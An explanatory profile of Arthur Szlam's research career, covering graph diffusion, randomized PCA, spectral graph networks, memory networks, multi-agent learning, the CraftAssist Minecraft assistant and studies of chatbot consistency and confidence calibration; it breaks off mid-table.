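# Arthur Szlam: from applied mathematics to Facebook AI Research and Google DeepMind

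## Who is Arthur Szlam, and what mathematics did he start from?

Arthur Szlam is an applied mathematician who became a machine-learning researcher. He taught at the City College of New York, joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR, later part of Meta) and then moved to Google DeepMind. His papers range from the geometry of data sets to chatbots and the training of language models, which are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. He has rarely worked alone, so most of the ideas credited to him are joint work. Every paper from 2022 to 2024 listed under his name in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, has at least three authors.

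### From Yale to City College

Szlam received his doctorate from Yale in 2006. His page in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of mathematicians' doctorates, lists his thesis as "Multiscale Analysis on Graphs and Applications" and his advisers as Ronald Coifman and Mauro Maggioni.

The addresses on his papers show where he worked over the next few years. He was in the mathematics department of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) when he wrote *A randomized algorithm for principal component analysis* with Rokhlin and Tygert (2008). He then went to the Courant Institute, New York University's mathematics institute, which is his address on *Total Variation and Cheeger Cuts*, written with Xavier Bresson of UCLA. He apparently went straight from Courant to City College, since *Structured sparse coding via lateral inhibition* (Gregor, Szlam and LeCun) lists a City College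 address for him above a Courant e-mail account.

Szlam was still at the City College of New York when he won a Sloan Fellowship, a yearly award for distinguished work and promise in a researcher's field. The mathematics department announced it on 15 February 2013 in *Arthur Szlam wins Sloan Fellowship*.

### Random walks on data

A photograph of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so a collection of such photographs is a cloud of points in 784 dimensions. Two photographs whose pixels nearly match very likely show the same thing, but when two are far apart, the distance between them is little help in telling whether they do. Diffusion on data, a random walk between similar data points, recovers the large-scale shape of the cloud from the short distances alone.

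Szlam, Maggioni and Coifman (2008), in *Regularization on Graphs with Function-adapted Diffusion Processes*, describe the usual way to define a random walk on a set of data points. Each point becomes a node in a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. The link between points x and y gets a weight W(x,y) = exp(−ρ(x,y)²/σ), where ρ is the distance between the points and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. In practice one keeps only the links from each point to its nearest neighbours. The diagonal matrix D holds the total weight at each node, and P = D⁻¹W divides each row of W by its total. Every row of P then sums to 1, so P(x,y) is the probability that a walker at x steps to y. The corresponding entry of the matrix power Pᵗ, written Pᵗ(x,y), is the probability that a walker who started at x is at y after t steps.

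Three points in a line show what the powers of P add. Each point has weight 1 with itself and with its immediate neighbours, and the two ends have weight 0 with each other. A walker at the left end stays or moves to the middle, each with probability 1/2, and a walker in the middle goes to any of the three points with probability 1/3. After two steps from the left end, the walker is at the left end with probability 5/12, in the middle with probability 5/12, and at the right end with probability 1/6. P² therefore links the two ends through the middle point, even though they have no direct similarity.

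Pᵗ adds up all the chains between each pair of points. The diffusion distance between x and y is the length of the difference between their rows of Pᵗ, so two points are close when walkers from them tend to end up in the same places. This makes the method robust. Moving or mislabelling a handful of points can change a point's nearest neighbour, but it barely changes how walkers move through the whole network.

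The matrix P also smooths functions on the graph. If f assigns a number to each point, Pf replaces each number with a weighted average over the point's neighbours. Applying P repeatedly is the graph's version of heat spreading through a solid. This gives a simple classifier for the common case where labels are hard to obtain. The classifier starts with a few labelled points, spreads their labels along the graph, and gives every other point the class that reaches it most strongly.

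Most of Szlam's early work depends on a second way to describe the smoothing. An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix only rescales. The eigenvectors of P range from patterns that vary slowly over the graph to patterns that oscillate from node to node, and repeated averaging damps the ones that oscillate fastest. But each pattern extends over the entire data set, so if a function is rough in one region, the eigenvectors approximate it poorly everywhere.

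Coifman and Maggioni's answer was the diffusion wavelet, a pattern that occupies a limited region at a chosen scale. *Wavelets on Graphs via Spectral Graph Theory* (2009) describes the theory as based on compressed representations of powers of a diffusion operator. While he was still a student, Szlam worked on two extensions with James Bremer, Coifman and Maggioni. *Harmonic analysis on directed graphs and applications* (2018) cites them as biorthogonal diffusion wavelets (2005) and diffusion wavelet packets (2006).

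Function-adapted diffusion, the subject of the 2008 paper, goes back to the same period: *Multiscale Geometric Methods for Data Sets II* (2011) lists a Yale technical report on it from July 2006. It starts from a weakness in everything above. Smoothing helps only if the function one wants really is smooth over the data. A photograph isn't smooth over its grid of pixels, because its edges are where the brightness jumps, and plain diffusion blurs exactly those. Szlam and his advisers proposed to change the graph and leave the smoothing alone. Given a rough estimate g of the function, they set

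W(x,y) = exp(−|x − y|²/σ₁ − |g(x) − g(y)|²/σ₂).

When σ₂ is small, the walker moves only between points that are near each other and have similar values of g, so averaging happens along an edge and rarely across it.

For images, the authors compared small patches around each pixel instead of single pixel values. In one example they used 7 by 7 patches, linked each pixel only to candidates among its 81 nearest pixels, and applied the averaging three times, mixing in a little of the noisy original at each step. They pointed out that this graph reproduces an existing filter, non-local means, which is therefore heat flow on the set of patches. Their evidence for images consists of pictures produced with hand-chosen parameters.

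The classification tests are better evidence. The authors spread 100 known labels over each data set, used the resulting guesses as extra coordinates, rebuilt the graph and spread the labels again. On 10,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, one version of the procedure cut the error from 9.0% to 6.9%. The method beat the best published results on three of seven benchmark data sets. The authors called this comparison unfair, partly because they reported results from their best graph settings.

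It could also fail badly. On an artificial data set made of two round clouds, where the original geometry already separates the classes as well as anything can, one variant raised the error from 23.1% to 41.3%. On a set of brain-computer recordings the first guess was so poor that there was nothing to build on. So the method pays when the classes have structure that the raw distances miss and the first guess catches some of it. That seems to me

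an many natural data sets, though the authors offer it as their experience and not as a theorem.

### Faster linear algebra and sparse codes

Before building any graph for those tests, Szlam and his advisers compressed each data set to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA keeps the few directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. It does this by replacing a large matrix A with the closest matrix of low rank k, which can be built from just k patterns. The singular values of A, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure the strength of its patterns from strongest to weakest, and the smallest possible error is σₖ₊₁, the strength of the first pattern left out.

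Computing that best answer exactly is slow for big matrices, and the error bounds for the fast methods of the time were too loose for some data. For a matrix with m rows, a standard fast method guaranteed an error of at most 10√m times σₖ₊₁, which is 1,000 times σₖ₊₁ for 10,000 rows. If the strongest pattern is only 100 times as strong as the noise, which is common in data analysis, that bound allows an error ten times the size of the matrix itself. Rokhlin and colleagues note that the "approximation" can then be effectively unrelated to the data.

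Their algorithm takes five steps:

1. Draw a matrix G of random numbers with slightly more than k rows, say k + 12, and compute R = G(AAᵀ)ⁱA for a small whole number i.
2. Find k perpendicular directions that capture R as well as possible, and make them the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Compute T = AQ, which has only k columns.
4. Decompose T exactly as UΣWᵀ, which is cheap because T is thin.
5. Set V = QW. The approximation to A is UΣVᵀ.

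The random combinations in step 1 pick up the strong patterns because those dominate almost any mixture of the rows. The power i helps with noisy data by raising each singular value to the power 2i + 1, so a pattern 10 times as strong as the noise becomes 1,000 times as strong when i = 1. The error is at most C·m^(1/(4i+2)) times the best possible. For 10,000 rows, m^(1/(4i+2)) falls from 100 at i = 0 to about 4.6 at i = 1 and 2.5 at i = 2.

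With suitable settings, the probability of failure is negligible (below 10⁻¹⁵), but the theorem allows the constant C to be very large. The claim that C stays below 10 rests on numerical tests with artificial matrices. Szlam, Kluger and Tygert (2014) later found, in *An implementation of a randomized algorithm for principal component analysis*, that their software's default settings matched or beat the standard routines, often by a wide margin. They also warned against using the randomized methods on their own to find small singular values.

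He also returned to graphs while at UCLA and Courant. In *A Total Variation-based Graph Clustering Algorithm for Cheeger Ratio Cuts*, Szlam and Bresson (2009) studied how to split a graph's nodes into two sizeable groups with little edge weight between them. They replaced the yes-or-no choice at each node with a continuous value, proved that the two problems are equivalent, and solved the new one with techniques from image processing.

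In New York, Szlam also worked with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images. The Courant Institute's page for LeCun's project on learning visual features lists Szlam among the participants. Much of the project concerned sparse coding, which describes each signal x as a combination of a few elements from a learned dictionary W. The method looks for a dictionary and a code z, with at most q nonzero entries, that make ‖Wz − x‖² small. Szlam, Kavukcuoglu and LeCun (2010), in *Convolutional Matching Pursuit and Dictionary Training*, let each dictionary element appear anywhere in an image, and could reconstruct a face from 40 filter responses. Gregor and colleagues added a penalty for using particular pairs of elements together, and showed that these penalties could be learned from data.

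Finding the best sparse code for an input is slow. In *Fast approximations to structured sparse coding and applications to object classification*, Szlam, Gregor and LeCun (2012) sped up the coding with a decision tree. The tree assigns each input a short list of permitted dictionary elements, and a single stored matrix then gives the coefficients. Their whole recognition system ran at 20 frames per second on a laptop, with little loss of accuracy.

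### Convolution on a graph

Szlam's work with LeCun led him from dictionaries to neural networks. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Researchers train the network by repeatedly measuring its error on examples, computing the gradient (how a small change in each weight would change the error), and moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

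A layer that connects n inputs to n outputs without restriction has n² weights. Convolutional networks need far fewer because they slide one small filter across the whole image and reuse its weights at every position. This requires a grid, so it doesn't work directly for weather stations or members of a social network, which have neighbours but no consistent equivalent of "one step to the right".

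*Spectral Networks and Deep Locally Connected Networks on Graphs* (2013) offered two ways around this. Joan Bruna, Wojciech Zaremba and LeCun, of New York University, wrote it with Szlam, who was at City College. One approach, the spatial construction, keeps the idea of neighbourhoods. Each filter takes input only from nearby nodes, and the network merges clusters of nodes in deeper layers. This construction works on rather irregular graphs, but each neighbourhood needs its own weights.

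The spectral construction recovers weight sharing. On a grid, convolution is equivalent to splitting the signal into waves, multiplying each wave by a number, and adding the waves up again. On a graph, the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, take the place of the waves. For any signal x, xᵀLx adds up W(i,j)(x(i) − x(j))² over the links, so it is small when linked nodes have similar values. The eigenvectors of L therefore range from smooth to rough, and their eigenvalues act as frequencies.

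The three nodes in a line show the whole procedure. The weight of a node with itself cancels in D − W, which leaves

L = [1 −1 0; −1 2 −1; 0 −1 1].

Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, with patterns (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). Put a signal of 3 on the first node and nothing elsewhere. Then

(3, 0, 0) = 1·(1, 1, 1) + 1.5·(1, 0, −1) + 0.5·(1, −2, 1).

Keeping the first component, halving the second and dropping the third gives (1, 1, 1) + 0.75·(1, 0, −1) = (1.75, 1, 0.25). The spike has spread along the line, and the total is still 3. A spectral network does the same on a larger graph, but with multipliers set during training.

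A filter with one multiplier per frequency still has many weights on a large graph, and it may not be local. With ordinary waves, a filter that covers a small region has multipliers that change gradually from one frequency to the next. Bruna and colleagues applied this idea to graphs by learning a few multipliers and interpolating the rest with a smooth curve, so the number of weights per filter need not grow with the graph.

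They tested this on two altered versions of the MNIST digits. In the first, they kept only 400 randomly placed pixels of each image. In the second, they projected the digits onto 4,096 random points on a sphere, with either mild or arbitrary rotations, and removed the nines because a rotated nine looks like a six. The table gives the percentage of digits that each method misclassified.

| Method | Weights, 400 pixels | Error, 400 pixels | Error, sphere, mild rotation | Error, sphere, any rotation |
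|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | none | 4.11 | 19 | 80 |
| Fully connected network | 360,000 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 52 |
| Spatial, two filter layers | 160,000 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 63 |
| Spectral, free multipliers | 3,200 | 2.6 | 7 | 56 |
| Spectral, smooth multipliers | 1,600 | 2.3 | 6 | 50 |

Smoothing the multipliers helped in all three tests, and on the 400 pixels it also halved the number of weights. A wider smooth network matched the fully connected network's 1.8% error with 5,000 weights instead of 360,000. The method's main advantage is that it needs fewer weights. The spatial network was the most accurate on the first test and the fully connected network on the second, while an error of 50% on the third is poor for any network. These were toy problems on graphs that came from a plane and a sphere, and the authors said they wanted to move on to less artificial problems, such as film recommendations.

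*Deep Convolutional Networks on Graph-Structured Data* (2015) built directly on the spectral construction, using a rescaled Laplacian. The 2016 review *Geometric deep learning*, which Szlam wrote with Michael Bronstein, Bruna, LeCun and Pierre Vandergheynst, placed this approach within a wider family of neural networks for graphs and curved surfaces. It also described a serious limitation: multipliers learned on one graph may be meaningless on another, because the eigenvectors change. For example, linking the two ends of the three-node line makes a triangle, whose eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3. Because the second and third frequencies are now equal, they no longer have a unique pair of patterns, and "halve the second, drop the third" is no longer well defined.

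## What did he work on after moving to Facebook AI Research?

Szlam moved to Facebook between late 2013 and the middle of 2015, most likely in 2014. His 2013 paper on graph networks with Bruna and LeCun still listed him at City College. LeCun joined Facebook in December 2013, according to his Meta AI staff profile, *Yann LeCun*. A year later, *Video (language) modeling* (Ranzato, Szlam and colleagues, 2014) listed Szlam at Facebook AI Research. That isn't conclusive, because authors can change their listed addresses when they revise a preprint.

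Szlam had joined Facebook AI Research by June 2015, when it was listed as his affiliation on *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (Denton, Chintala and colleagues, 2015). The paper introduced LAPGAN, an image generator that starts with a tiny picture and enlarges it repeatedly, adding finer detail each time. Volunteers mistook about 40% of its samples for real photographs, compared with 10% for an earlier generator of the same type.

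In the video paper, Ranzato and colleagues cut each frame into 8-by-8-pixel patches and replaced every patch with the nearest of 10,000 typical ones, which amounts to sparse coding with a single dictionary element per patch. They then trained a network to predict the next patch, as a language model predicts the next word. They measured its performance by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a standard collection of action clips, their best network reached a perplexity of 15, against 29 for a simple table of which patch tends to follow which. But it had learned little about the direction of time, since playing clips backwards raised its perplexity only from 12.2 to 12.3.

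### A memory that a network can search

Researchers at the time usually processed text with recurrent networks, which read one word after another and keep a running summary. Early details tend to fade from the summary. A memory network instead stores every sentence and looks up the relevant ones.

Weston, Chopra and Bordes had already built such a network, but it picked the single best-matching sentence at each step. A small change in the weights usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the gradient can't be used to improve it. They therefore needed training data that was labeled with the sentences supporting each answer.

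Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, replaced the choice with a weighted average. The other two authors were Jason Weston and Rob Fergus, both at Facebook, while Sainbayar Sukhbaatar was at New York University. Their network stores sentence i as a vector mᵢ, in the simplest version the sum of learned vectors for its words, and turns the question into a vector u in the same way. The match score of a sentence is the dot product u·mᵢ, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

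pᵢ = exp(u·mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u·mⱼ).

Each sentence also has a second learned vector, cᵢ, which holds what the sentence contributes to the result. The network computes the weighted sum o = Σ pᵢcᵢ and adds it to the question vector u. It can predict the answer from the sum u + o, or use that sum as a new question and read the memory again.

Suppose the memory holds three sentences: John took the milk, John moved to the hallway, and Mary went to the bedroom. The question is where the milk is, and the sentences' match scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

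The effect of a second pass can be seen with invented vectors in which the first number stands for the milk and the second for John. The question u = (2, 0) and the stored vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) give the scores above. If c₁ is (0, 3) and the other two output vectors are zero, then o = 0.665·(0, 3), or about (0, 2). The new question is u + o = (2, 2), which concerns John as well as the milk. The scores become 2, 5 and 0, and the hallway sentence gets about 95% of the weight.

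A trained network did much the same on a five-sentence story about milk. Its first two passes gave weights of 0.88 and 1.00 to the sentence where John takes the milk, and its third gave 1.00 to the sentence where he moves to the hallway.

Adding up word vectors ignores word order, so the authors also tried weighting each word by its position. They gave each place in the story a learned vector, because the answer depends on which of John's moves came last.

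They tested the network on 20 kinds of artificial question, with a vocabulary of only 177 words. They compared it with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with cells that store information, and with a version of the earlier memory network that had to infer the supporting sentences from shared words. The table gives the mean error in percent, by number of training examples for each kind of question.

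| Method | Supporting sentences marked? | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier memory network | yes | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| End-to-end memory network, best version | no | 12.4 | 4.2 |
| Earlier memory network, guessing from shared words | no | 40.2 | 39.2 |
| LSTM | no | 51.3 | 36.4 |

Without the marks, the error nearly doubled on the smaller training set, but more data and a larger network closed most of the gap. When an answer depended on three separate sentences, the best version trained on 1,000 examples was wrong 21.9% of the time, while the earlier network made no mistakes. In one series of tests, a second pass cut the mean error from 25.8% to 15.6%, and a third cut it to 13.3%. Some training runs failed badly because of an unlucky start, so the team trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

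As a result, their network could learn from text nobody had marked up. For language modelling, they stored each earlier word as a separate memory, replaced the question with a constant, and had the network predict the next word. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, it reached a perplexity of 111, against 115 for the best comparison network. On text from Wikipedia, it reached 147, against 154. These are small gains over networks of comparable complexity, and the researchers acknowledged that much larger LSTMs were among the models with the best results.

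The weighted lookup is a form of attention, in which a network weights stored items by relevance and adds them up. Sukhbaatar and colleagues credited it to Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, who had used it for translation, and to Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, who had used it in their Neural Turing Machine. Their contribution was to make several passes over a large memory and to train the whole process from the answers alone.

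The memory network was one of several forerunners of the transformer, the 2017 design behind most later language models. The transformer's queries, keys and values correspond closely to u, mᵢ and cᵢ. It also adds the result of each lookup back to a running vector, and its stacked layers resemble the memory network's repeated passes. But in a transformer every word produces several queries of its own at once, and each layer processes the results further before the next lookup.

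The authors expected problems with larger memories because the softmax gives some weight to every stored item. Szlam later worked on memory again with Sukhbaatar and Weston. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning papers, lists their 2021 paper on learning to forget by letting memories expire, and dblp lists their 2023 paper on reasoning and memorizing with "self-notes".

### Agents that share information and agents that set tasks

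Szlam, Sukhbaatar and Fergus also worked on agents, programs that act in an environment. Several agents that each see only part of a scene need to exchange information, and engineers usually fixed in advance what the agents would send. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, let training decide. In their system, CommNet, agent j has an internal state hⱼ, a list of numbers, and receives the average of the other agents' states:

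cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) Σₖ≠ⱼ hₖ,

where J is the number of agents. If three agents have states 6, 0 and 3, they receive 1.5, 4.5 and 3. A shared network then computes each agent's next state from hⱼ and cⱼ, and after a few such exchanges every agent chooses an action. The averaging is one step of the random walk from Szlam's early work, on a graph that links each agent to all the others. Because it is smooth, the gradient passes through it, and the agents learn what to send while they learn how to act.

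The main test was a simulated road junction. Each car saw only the squares next to it, and a run failed if any two cars collided within 40 steps. With LSTMs controlling the cars, CommNet failed in 1.6% of runs, compared with 9.4% for cars that couldn't communicate. With plain recurrent networks on a harder map of four connected junctions, the failure rates were 22.5% and 26.9%, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs.

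A simpler test is less convincing than it looks, because the comparison system did worse than chance. Five agents had to pull five different levers. CommNet, trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding the results of actions), pulled 94% of the levers, while the system without communication pulled 59%. Five agents choosing at random would pull 67% on average.

Rewards bring a problem of their own. An agent that earns a reward only for completing a long task may never stumble on it, and then it has nothing to learn from. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, had the agent practise first on tasks of its own making. Two controllers, Alice and Bob, take turns operating the same body. Alice performs some actions and stops. Bob must then either undo them or, after a reset, reach the same end state. The rewards are

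R_B = −γt_B and R_A = γ·max(0, t_B − t_A),

where t_A and t_B are the steps that Alice and Bob take and γ is a scaling factor. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time that Alice left over.

Suppose that an episode lasts at most 30 steps and γ is 1. If Alice sets a task in 3 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 27 and Alice's reward is 24. If the task takes Alice 8 steps and Bob fails, the reward is only 14. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't yet do, which is also the easiest one for Bob to learn next. Once Bob can do it in 3 steps, Alice gets no reward for it and has to find something slightly harder, so the tasks form a curriculum that nobody had to design.

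The paper also shows where the process ends in a small environment with predictable moves. Suppose neither controller can improve while the other stays the same. Alice must then be getting no reward, because Bob could improve by taking the fastest route on any task where Bob was slower than Alice. Bob must also be fast on tasks that Alice never sets, because Alice could get a reward by setting any task on which Bob was slow.

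In the strategy game StarCraft, an agent had to mine minerals, build a barracks and train soldiers, but was rewarded only for the soldiers. Self-play greatly sped up learning, and the agent ended with a higher reward than one that earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This comparison does not count the practice episodes as training time. In a maze where the real task began in the dark, copying Alice worked poorly if the light was usually on during practice, because Bob then rarely had to switch it on. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021) later applied the method to robots.

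### An assistant in Minecraft

In Szlam's largest project at Facebook, people set the tasks. Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?*, proposed an assistant that would do whatever a player asked for in Minecraft, a game in which people build with blocks on a coarse three-dimensional grid. AI had become superhuman at several single, difficult tasks, but they wanted an assistant that was competent at a great many easy tasks that people describe badly.

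Minecraft suited this because carrying out a request there is easy. A program can read the position of every block directly from the game, and ordinary scripts can handle walking and building. Players might ask for almost anything, so "the language understanding problem is front and center," Szlam told Digital Trends, which named him as head of the project. Szlam and his colleagues expected most requests to fall within a small range, so an assistant could be useful long before it understood everything. The game also provides clues to what words mean. A program that has not seen the word "smiley" before can infer from "build a smiley" that it is something made of blocks. Players might also enjoy teaching the assistant if its mistakes were funny.

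Szlam and his co-authors said they didn't consider the scripts cheating, though many researchers would have objected to them. Those researchers used games to test whether a single network could learn to see, move and plan from scratch, and the scripts gave it the answers. Szlam's team wanted to study how a program works out what a person means, and learning to walk would have been a distraction. They also had no data for training one network on the whole job, since nobody had yet played with such an assistant. They conceded that hand-written parts might never scale beyond simple behaviour.

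Their examples show what they thought an assistant could and couldn't do in 2019. They thought a request for a tower 15 blocks tall with a giant smiley on top was within reach, but that the technology of the time couldn't handle a player who interrupted to ask for every other block to be red, then taught the assistant the phrase "every other" by building an example. Matthew Guzdial, an outside researcher at the University of Alberta, similarly said in The Daily Beast's *Facebook Wants Gamers to Play Minecraft With Its AI Powered Character* that basic commands would work but complex tasks might be impossible. In 2026, language-model agents can follow open-ended instructions like these, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

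*CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019) described the first version of the assistant. When a player types "go to the blue house", a neural network translates the sentence into a structured command whose action is a move and whose destination is an object with the name "house" and the colour "blue". The network's only input is the text. A script then searches a database of known objects for a blue house and finds its coordinates, and a third component plans the path and takes the steps. If two objects fit a description, the assistant can ask which one the player means.

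Little of the training data came from real conversation. A program generated 800,000 commands from templates, and paid workers reworded 25,402 of them. Workers wrote another 2,513 by imagining what they might ask the assistant, and only 708 came from people playing with it. By the following year, Srinet, Jernite and colleagues (2020) had a dataset of about 7,000 human utterances, described in *CraftAssist Instruction Parsing*.

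Gray and colleagues acknowledged that extending the design took work, since each new ability usually needed a new kind of structured command, new code to carry it out and new training examples. A mistake by one component could also cause errors in the next.

Facebook AI's *CraftAssist, a platform for collaborative AI bots in Minecraft* (2019) announced the release of the code and data in July of that year. The code was last changed in November 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. *droidlet* (Pratik, Chintala and colleagues, 2021), with Szlam as last author, extended the design to robots. It kept the language component, the database and the task queue, and made the parts underneath swappable. The same framework could then run a wheeled robot or a Minecraft character, though most of the actions were still scripts.

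The original aim of learning from people was tested most fully in *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (Sun, Carlson and colleagues, 2022). The researchers put a droidlet agent in a Minecraft-like block world and connected it to paid workers over 22 rounds. The workers gave commands and reported whether the agent had understood them. Other workers supplied the correct structured commands, and the system retrained the language network. In the later rounds, it also put the new version into use automatically. None of the workers needed to know how the agent worked internally.

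The language network improved steadily on the new commands. When workers reported a misunderstanding, they were right 89% of the time, but they caught only an estimated 43% of misunderstandings. Training only on the failures caused problems in early rounds, so the team switched to training on all the commands. The updated networks also did worse than the original on the old test commands, although further training on the old data recovered nearly all the loss. The agent was improving within a fixed set of abilities, and a request to play chess would still have failed because the command language had no way to express it.

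Other researchers have kept working on the problem. *IDAT* (2024), a dataset and toolkit for agents that carry out tasks interactively, cites both the 2019 proposal and the 2022 study. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also uses a Minecraft building assistant, but the player doesn't describe the house, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the player builds. It earns a reward for each change that brings the structure closer to the finished house.

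## What did his chatbot research find about consistency, confidence and safety?

Players could tell whether the Minecraft assistant had understood an order by watching what it did. Szlam's other language work at Facebook was on small talk, where there is no task to check a reply against. In *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020), Facebook AI Research acknowledged that chatbots could not yet stay interesting, consistent, accurate and reliably inoffensive over a range of topics. Szlam worked on consistency mainly with Jason Weston, his co-author on memory networks. He and his Facebook colleagues Emily Dinan and Y-Lan Boureau studied how a chatbot should word answers that may well be wrong.

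### Keeping to one character

A network trained on small talk from thousands of strangers doesn't learn a single, consistent identity. One early chatbot said it was a lawyer and, in the next exchange, said it was a doctor. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) gave the network a character to play. Paid workers wrote 1,155 profiles, each with at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". Other workers then chatted in pairs, each acting out a profile. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, contains 162,064 messages from 10,907 conversations.

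Some of the team's models used a memory network to read the profile. The network stored the profile sentences in place of a story and added the relevant ones to its summary of the conversation before picking a reply. In one test, the strongest model picked the true next message from 20 candidates 34.9% of the time without a profile and 51.1% with one. But almost all of that gain came from matching words. When the profile expressed related facts in different words, such as being a fan of Michael Jordan instead of liking basketball, the score fell to 35.1%.

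People who chatted with this model rated its consistency 3.44 out of 5 with a profile and 3.36 without, while human partners scored 4.36. With 100 conversations per model and ratings that typically varied by about 1.3 points, a gap of 0.08 could easily be chance. When raters were shown two profiles, they picked the right one 81% of the time, compared with 59% for the model that had none. The profile therefore affected what the chatbot talked about, but there is little sign that it stopped the chatbot from contradicting itself.

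*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) addressed the contradictions directly. Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Workers reduced each Persona-Chat profile sentence to a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog), and the researchers matched chat messages to the triples automatically. Two sentences with the same triple count as agreeing, while "short" and "tall", or liking and disliking the same thing, count as a contradiction. This produced 310,110 training pairs without anyone labelling each one.

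A detector trained on these pairs can then veto replies. The chatbot gives each candidate reply a score sᵢ, with s₁ the highest. The detector adds a contradiction score cᵢ, which is 0 if the reply fits the profile and otherwise equals the detector's confidence in the clearest conflict. The new score is

sᵢ − λ(s₁ − s₁₀)cᵢ,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a top reply that certainly contradicts the profile ends up with the score s₁₀, which puts it level with the tenth candidate. In one example the profile contained "I love country music", yet the two highest-ranked replies expressed a dislike of country. The penalty moved both below harmless alternatives.

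On a test about possessions such as pets, the share of contradictory first choices fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. The test suited the method because the same kind of triple defined both the test's contradictions and the detector's training data. The gain was smaller in live conversations, where people judged about 25% of replies contradictory without the detector and 16% with it, after an adjustment for strict and lenient raters. Both estimates were uncertain by several percentage points. *MoCoRP* (2025) still cites the dataset as a resource for keeping chatbots in character.

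A chatbot can also take on the identity of the person it is talking to. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, measured this in LIGHT, a fantasy text game where every speaker has a name and a description. In one conversation, the chatbot was supposed to be a guest talking to a thief, but it said it was the thief and had come to steal. Raters found mistaken identity in 6.45% of the chatbot's messages, affecting 35.1% of conversations.

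The error rate rose to 7.35% when the researchers lengthened the network's input from 128 word pieces to 1,024, which suggests that the mistakes did not happen simply because the character description no longer fit. Their best repair combined an extra attention step, which processed the character description again as the network wrote, with a separate classifier that chose the candidate reply that best matched the character. Mistakes fell to 2.23% of messages and 14.7% of conversations. People playing the same game made mistakes in 1.34% of messages.

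### Sounding only as sure as it should

Chatbots also get facts wrong, often without expressing any doubt. One answered that a kilogram of feathers outweighs a kilogram of stone, because feathers "are heavier than a kilogram of any other material". In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020), Sabrina Mielke, of Johns Hopkins University and Facebook, worked with Szlam, Dinan and Boureau on changing how confident a chatbot sounds, without correcting its errors. Linguistic calibration is the match between how confident an agent sounds and how likely its answer is to be right. A well-calibrated chatbot can still be wrong most of the time, provided that it sounds unsure when it is probably wrong.

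They tested BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion weights, on questions from the public collection TriviaQA. The chatbot had to answer from memory, with nothing to look up. For the final test, three paid workers judged each of 5,000 answers in two ways:

- For confidence, they recorded whether the chatbot admitted ignorance, expressed doubt or answered confidently.
- For correctness, they recorded whether the answer was right, right with false additions, wrong, or absurd or missing.

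The researchers put answers that ignored the question in a separate class and reduced correctness to right or wrong. They also merged admissions of ignorance with expressions of doubt, because the chatbot's many "I don't know, but I know that..." replies could fit either group. In a sample of 2,000 answers, all three workers agreed on whether an answer was right or wrong 94% of the time, but they agreed on the original confidence labels only 44% of the time.

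The team next trained a small network, called the calibrator, on 50,000 questions to predict whether BlenderBot's answers were right. One half of BlenderBot reads the question and the other half writes the answer, and both produce lists of numbers called internal states. The calibrator uses these states to estimate the probability that the answer is right, without access to the solution. A program marked each answer as right if it contained an accepted solution.

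To check the probabilities, the researchers sorted the test answers into 20 bins by predicted probability and compared the middle of each bin with the share of its answers that were right. The average gap was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small gap was easy to achieve because nearly all the answers were wrong. Giving every answer the same 4.8% chance of being right, which was BlenderBot's overall accuracy, would have produced a gap of about 0.023. The results from using the calibrator to control the wording are better evidence for it.

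A retrained version of BlenderBot rewords the answers. It receives the question, the original answer, a marker for the desired confidence and a marker for keeping the content unchanged. An earlier version, which did not receive the original answer, often changed the facts along with the tone. When the researchers requested confident wording, the earlier version kept only 57% of BlenderBot's right answers correct, compared with 88% for the final version.

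The complete system requests confident wording if the calibrator's probability is above 0.375, and doubtful wording otherwise. The researchers chose this threshold using 1,000 of the test questions and left those out of the results. They also dropped answers on which the workers did not reach a majority, which left 3,793.

| | Original BlenderBot | With calibrator and rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |
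| Confident and right | about 145 (13.7%) | 28 (38.9%) |
| Confident and wrong | about 917 | 44 |
| All answers that were right | 4.8% | 5.1% |

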